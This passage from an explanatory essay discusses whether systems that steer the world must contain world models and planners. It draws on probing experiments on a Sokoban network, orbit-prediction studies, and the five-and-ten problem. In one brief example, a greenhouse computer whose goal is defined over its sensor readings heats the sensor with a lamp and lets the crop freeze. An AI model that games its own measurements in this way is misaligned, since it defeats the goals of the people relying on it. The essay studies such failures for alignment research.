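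$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_1^2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_2^2} - \left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}\right)^2.$$

The last term represents the interaction between the parameters. He concludes that peaks are broadest when parameters interact little, but a stronger interaction lowers the determinant, and a lower determinant means a broader peak. If moving two parameters by $x$ and $y$ from their best values increases the loss by $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)+cxy$, the values that increase it by less than $\varepsilon$ cover an area of $2\pi\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This is about $6.3\varepsilon$ without interaction and $14.4\varepsilon$ when $c = 0.9$. If we instead measured breadth by the average increase in loss from small independent random changes, the interaction would make no difference, so neither measure supports his conclusion.

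A modular system need not contain a world model and a search process, since its modules could be organs like a heart and a liver. An example from Alex Flint, in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, comes closer to what Wentworth needs. A computer sends out simple robots every day, keeps the designs that collect the most of some resource, and sends out more like them. This process, which is also how the nursery chain works, is slow. An engineer could speed it up by using video from the robots to train a predictor of how well any design will do, then having the computer search for designs predicted to do well. The improved computer clearly has a world model and a planner, and it has them because they save time. But Flint suspects that this is just one of several architectures, and one that human engineers happen to like.

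### Models that never stand still

Flint also describes a planner in which nobody could locate a world model. It starts with some plan. At each step it draws a few possible world models at random, scores each by how well it fits the data, and adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work under each model, in proportion to the scores. In the long run it should reach the same plan as a system that first worked out a probability for every model and then planned using those probabilities.

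Suppose a heater has to match an unknown draught, and the loss is the square of the mismatch. Given the temperature records, a draught of 2 has probability 0.25 and a draught of 6 has probability 0.75. Flint's planner keeps nudging the output towards 2 or 6, three times as hard towards 6, and the output settles near 5, which is the best choice under those probabilities. But the planner never stores a list of probabilities or a best guess about the draught. Flint says someone with only the machine code might find it very hard to tell the modelling from the planning.

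This is a problem for Wentworth's definition, which requires separate subsystems. It is less of a problem for the used-model reading, because the planner does evaluate its plan against models of the draught, even though it discards each one immediately. The planner also generally needs more computation than one with a separate model. Flint would be very interested in a proof that the most efficient version must keep its model separate. Such a proof would strengthen the argument from limited resources.

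He also offers cruder counterexamples. A computer might wait 24 hours and then run a script that takes over thousands of other machines, without any model or planning. Adam Jermyn answers that this works only until somebody fixes the flaw in those machines, whereas a system that could model and plan would look for another. The computer therefore doesn't steer the world *robustly*, which Wentworth's statement requires. The more variety we require a system to cope with, the more such cases the statement excludes.

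### Changing the plan inside a game-playing network

The general question is open, but we can examine particular systems. To find out whether a system's choices depend on something inside it, an experimenter can change that thing and see whether the choices change to match. Having a model available doesn't guarantee that a system uses it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studies when agents consult a simulator and how they use its predictions, and, as the title indicates, they use it poorly.

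*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on a neural network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player on an 8-by-8 grid pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. It has three layers, runs each three times before every move, and learned from 250 million moves.

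First they looked for plans in the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, they trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict from that activity the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if at all. A second kind of probe predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square. Both did far better than probes given only the visible board, so the network itself had computed something about its future moves.

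The decoded arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and then a longer one that worked replaced it. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became better predictions of the network's later moves.

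Then they changed the plans. They built 25 levels in which the player could walk either a short way or a long way round to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections brought each set to 200. Left alone, the network took the short route. The experimenters added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns of similar strength from untrained probes:

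| Layer changed | Long walk, trained probe | Long walk, untrained probe | Long push, trained probe | Long push, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results varied widely among untrained probes, but the difference is large in nearly every row. In this system, the network's moves depend causally on the plan inside it.

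The experiment provides less evidence that the network ranks its actions by expected utility. The probes read the network's plan, which consists of its own future moves and pushes, not a model of what would happen under other moves. The evidence that the network compares plans consists of examples in which it replaces a bad route with a better one. A more direct test would change the network's representation of the maze, such as the position of a wall, or of the reward, and check whether the plan changes as an expected-utility calculation would require. Sokoban also involves no chance and the player sees the whole board, so there are no probabilities to weigh. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

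### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Experiments on networks that only make predictions show how far a system's internal model can differ from the one an observer would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). Because the simulation ran on Newton's laws, an observer might expect the network to have learned them.

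To check, Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on a new task, giving the strength of the force on each planet. A network that already worked with Newton's laws should learn this from a few examples. They then had a program search for the formula that best described the network's answers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas left out the distance between the planet and the sun. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

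They conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb. They also cite two studies that examined the internal workings of other networks, one trained on Othello and one on mathematics, and found "bags of heuristics" and no coherent world model. Their own test examines how a network behaves when it has to learn something new, not its internal workings, so it gives indirect evidence about the model the network was using before.

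Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found part of the reason in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the network started with an unrelated random code for each interval. After training, the codes still reflected the true positions only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

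Liu and colleagues then gave a network the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to keep its errors from building up. When the network could use a long stretch of past positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, much as Kepler described orbits. When they limited it to the most recent positions, which are all that Newton's laws require over short intervals, it learned to represent forces.

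So a network can succeed at this task with either kind of model, and which one it acquires depends on its designers' choices. We can't tell from good predictions alone whether the network could answer a question about forces. None of these networks chooses actions, so the results are about which model a system has, not whether it maximizes anything.

### Light frost and hard frost

Even if a system ranks its actions by expected utility using its own model, its utility function may differ from the observer's in more than the values it assigns. The observer's utility function is defined over states of the outside model, while the system's is defined over variables in its own model.

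*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts utility functions by whether they depend on the state of the environment or on the agent's observations, internal states or actions. Many states of the environment can produce the same observation, and many observations can lead to the same internal state, so the agent's internal state doesn't reflect some differences between environment states.

Suppose the greenhouse computer has a single variable for frost, which is either present or absent. The outside model distinguishes light frosts from hard ones. With the heater off, a light frost causes a loss of 5 and a hard frost a loss of 25. Three frosts in four are light, so the average loss is 10, which is the number the computer stores. The computer therefore gives one value to two states that the observer values very differently. This does no harm with the original sensor, because the mix of light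 and hard frosts is the same whatever the reading, so 10 is always the right number to use.

Now let the sensor signal "cold" with 5 volts in a light frost and 6 volts in a hard one. It still misses one frost in ten. In 100 nights, it also gives 16 false alarms, 12 at 5 volts and 4 at 6:

| Reading | Nights per 100 | Probability of frost | Loss if there is an unheated frost | Expected loss without heating |
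|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 volts | 25.5 | 0.53 | 5 | 2.65 |
| 6 volts | 8.5 | 0.53 | 25 | 13.24 |

Heating lowers utility by 3, so the best policy is to heat only at 6 volts, for an expected utility of −1.13 a night. The computer heats at both voltages and gets −1.22. It calculates correctly, and its probability of frost is exactly right at each voltage. But that probability is the same at both voltages, so the computer makes the same choice at both. No other pair of numbers for "frost" and "no frost" would help, because each action's expected utility would still be the same at both voltages.

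In general, let $m$ be a value of the system's own variable, such as "frost", that covers several outside states. The utility that the system ought to attach to $m$ and action $a$ after observation $o$ is

$$\sum_{s \in m} P(s \mid m, o)\, u(s,a).$$

The system can store this value as its own utility without loss if and only if the value is the same for every observation. Here it varies between −5 and −25 for an unheated frost, so no utility function over the system's variable can replace the observer's.

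Trained networks merge states in a similar way. Vafa and colleagues took a network that could predict legal moves in Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. On new tasks, the five kinds of network they tested gave more similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves than for boards whose legal moves differed. The player with more pieces at the end wins Othello, so a system that kept only the legal moves would have no variable over which to define that goal.

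### Goals over things nobody can observe

Coherence theorems don't establish what a system's utility depends on. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, Wentworth observes that these theorems yield utilities only over outcomes an agent can bet on, whereas economists and AI researchers routinely write down utilities over complete states of the world, most of which nobody can observe. He doesn't think they are wrong to do this, because people seem to him to value latent variables in their own world models, which are inferred rather than observed directly. A friend's happiness might be an example. Nobody could settle a bet on such a variable even in principle, so the theorems fit human goals badly.

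He conjectures that if the world has natural abstractions, meaning high-level summaries that many different systems would arrive at, then evolved agents should tend to have goals defined over their estimates of these. An observer who used the same abstractions could then state her utility in terms that match the system's. But natural concepts can be coarser or finer, and the computer lost 0.09 a night because of the coarser concept of frost, which covers both light and hard frosts.

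A system's utility might also depend on its observations themselves. Suppose the greenhouse computer counts "cold" readings, rather than frost, as bad. As long as it can affect the sensor only by heating the whole greenhouse, the observer may never notice the difference. If somebody installs a small lamp next to the sensor, the computer will switch on the lamp and let the tomatoes freeze.

Improving the system's model doesn't automatically bring its utility closer to the observer's. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "ontological crisis" for an agent's discovery that its goal was stated in terms that don't fit the real world, and lists what the agent should do then as an open problem. Suppose an engineer replaces the computer's frost variable with two, one for light frosts and one for hard frosts. The old utility function contains only the number 10. Losses of 5 for a light frost and 25 for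 a hard one average 10 in the usual mix, but so do losses of 9 and 13, or of 10 and 10. With either of the last two pairs, the computer goes on heating at both voltages. To pick the right pair, it would need information about tomatoes that isn't in its old utility function.

### A model that has to include its owner

The engineer can't turn the computer's model into the outside model by adding variables, because the outside model also covers the computer. Suppose the computer has 1,000 bits of memory and the rest of the greenhouse has a million bits of detail. A model that could represent every possible state of the whole would need 1,001,000 bits, far more than the computer has. The observer avoids this problem because she is outside the greenhouse.

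Learning doesn't necessarily help. Bayesian reasoning starts from a set of hypotheses and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. *Embedded Agency* points out that if an agent has no room for even one complete hypothesis, the true world is not in the set, and several theoretical guarantees about Bayesian learning no longer apply.

Size is not the only obstacle. The outside model also includes what the system will do. In the greenhouse, the observer knows that the heater always comes on after a "cold" reading. If the computer had this knowledge about itself and tried to work out the probability of damage with the heater off, it would get

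$$P(\text{damage} \mid \text{off}, \text{cold}) = \frac{P(\text{damage and off} \mid \text{cold})}{P(\text{off} \mid \text{cold})} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

The observer avoids this when she compares policies, because she substitutes each policy into her formula by hand. She can vary the system's behaviour, whereas a system that already knows what it will do treats that behaviour as another known fact.

Demski and Garrabrant show that this can go badly wrong, using the example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own program and how the world will respond, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the five earns more than taking the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

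Consider the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, whenever we can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, we can also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough will therefore find a proof and take the five.

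Everything this agent has proved is true, and it picks the option with the higher proven payoff, but it still ends up with half the money. The greenhouse computer avoids this problem because its model treats the heater as a switch that could go either way. The computer can therefore use the model to choose, but its model differs from the observer's about the computer itself.
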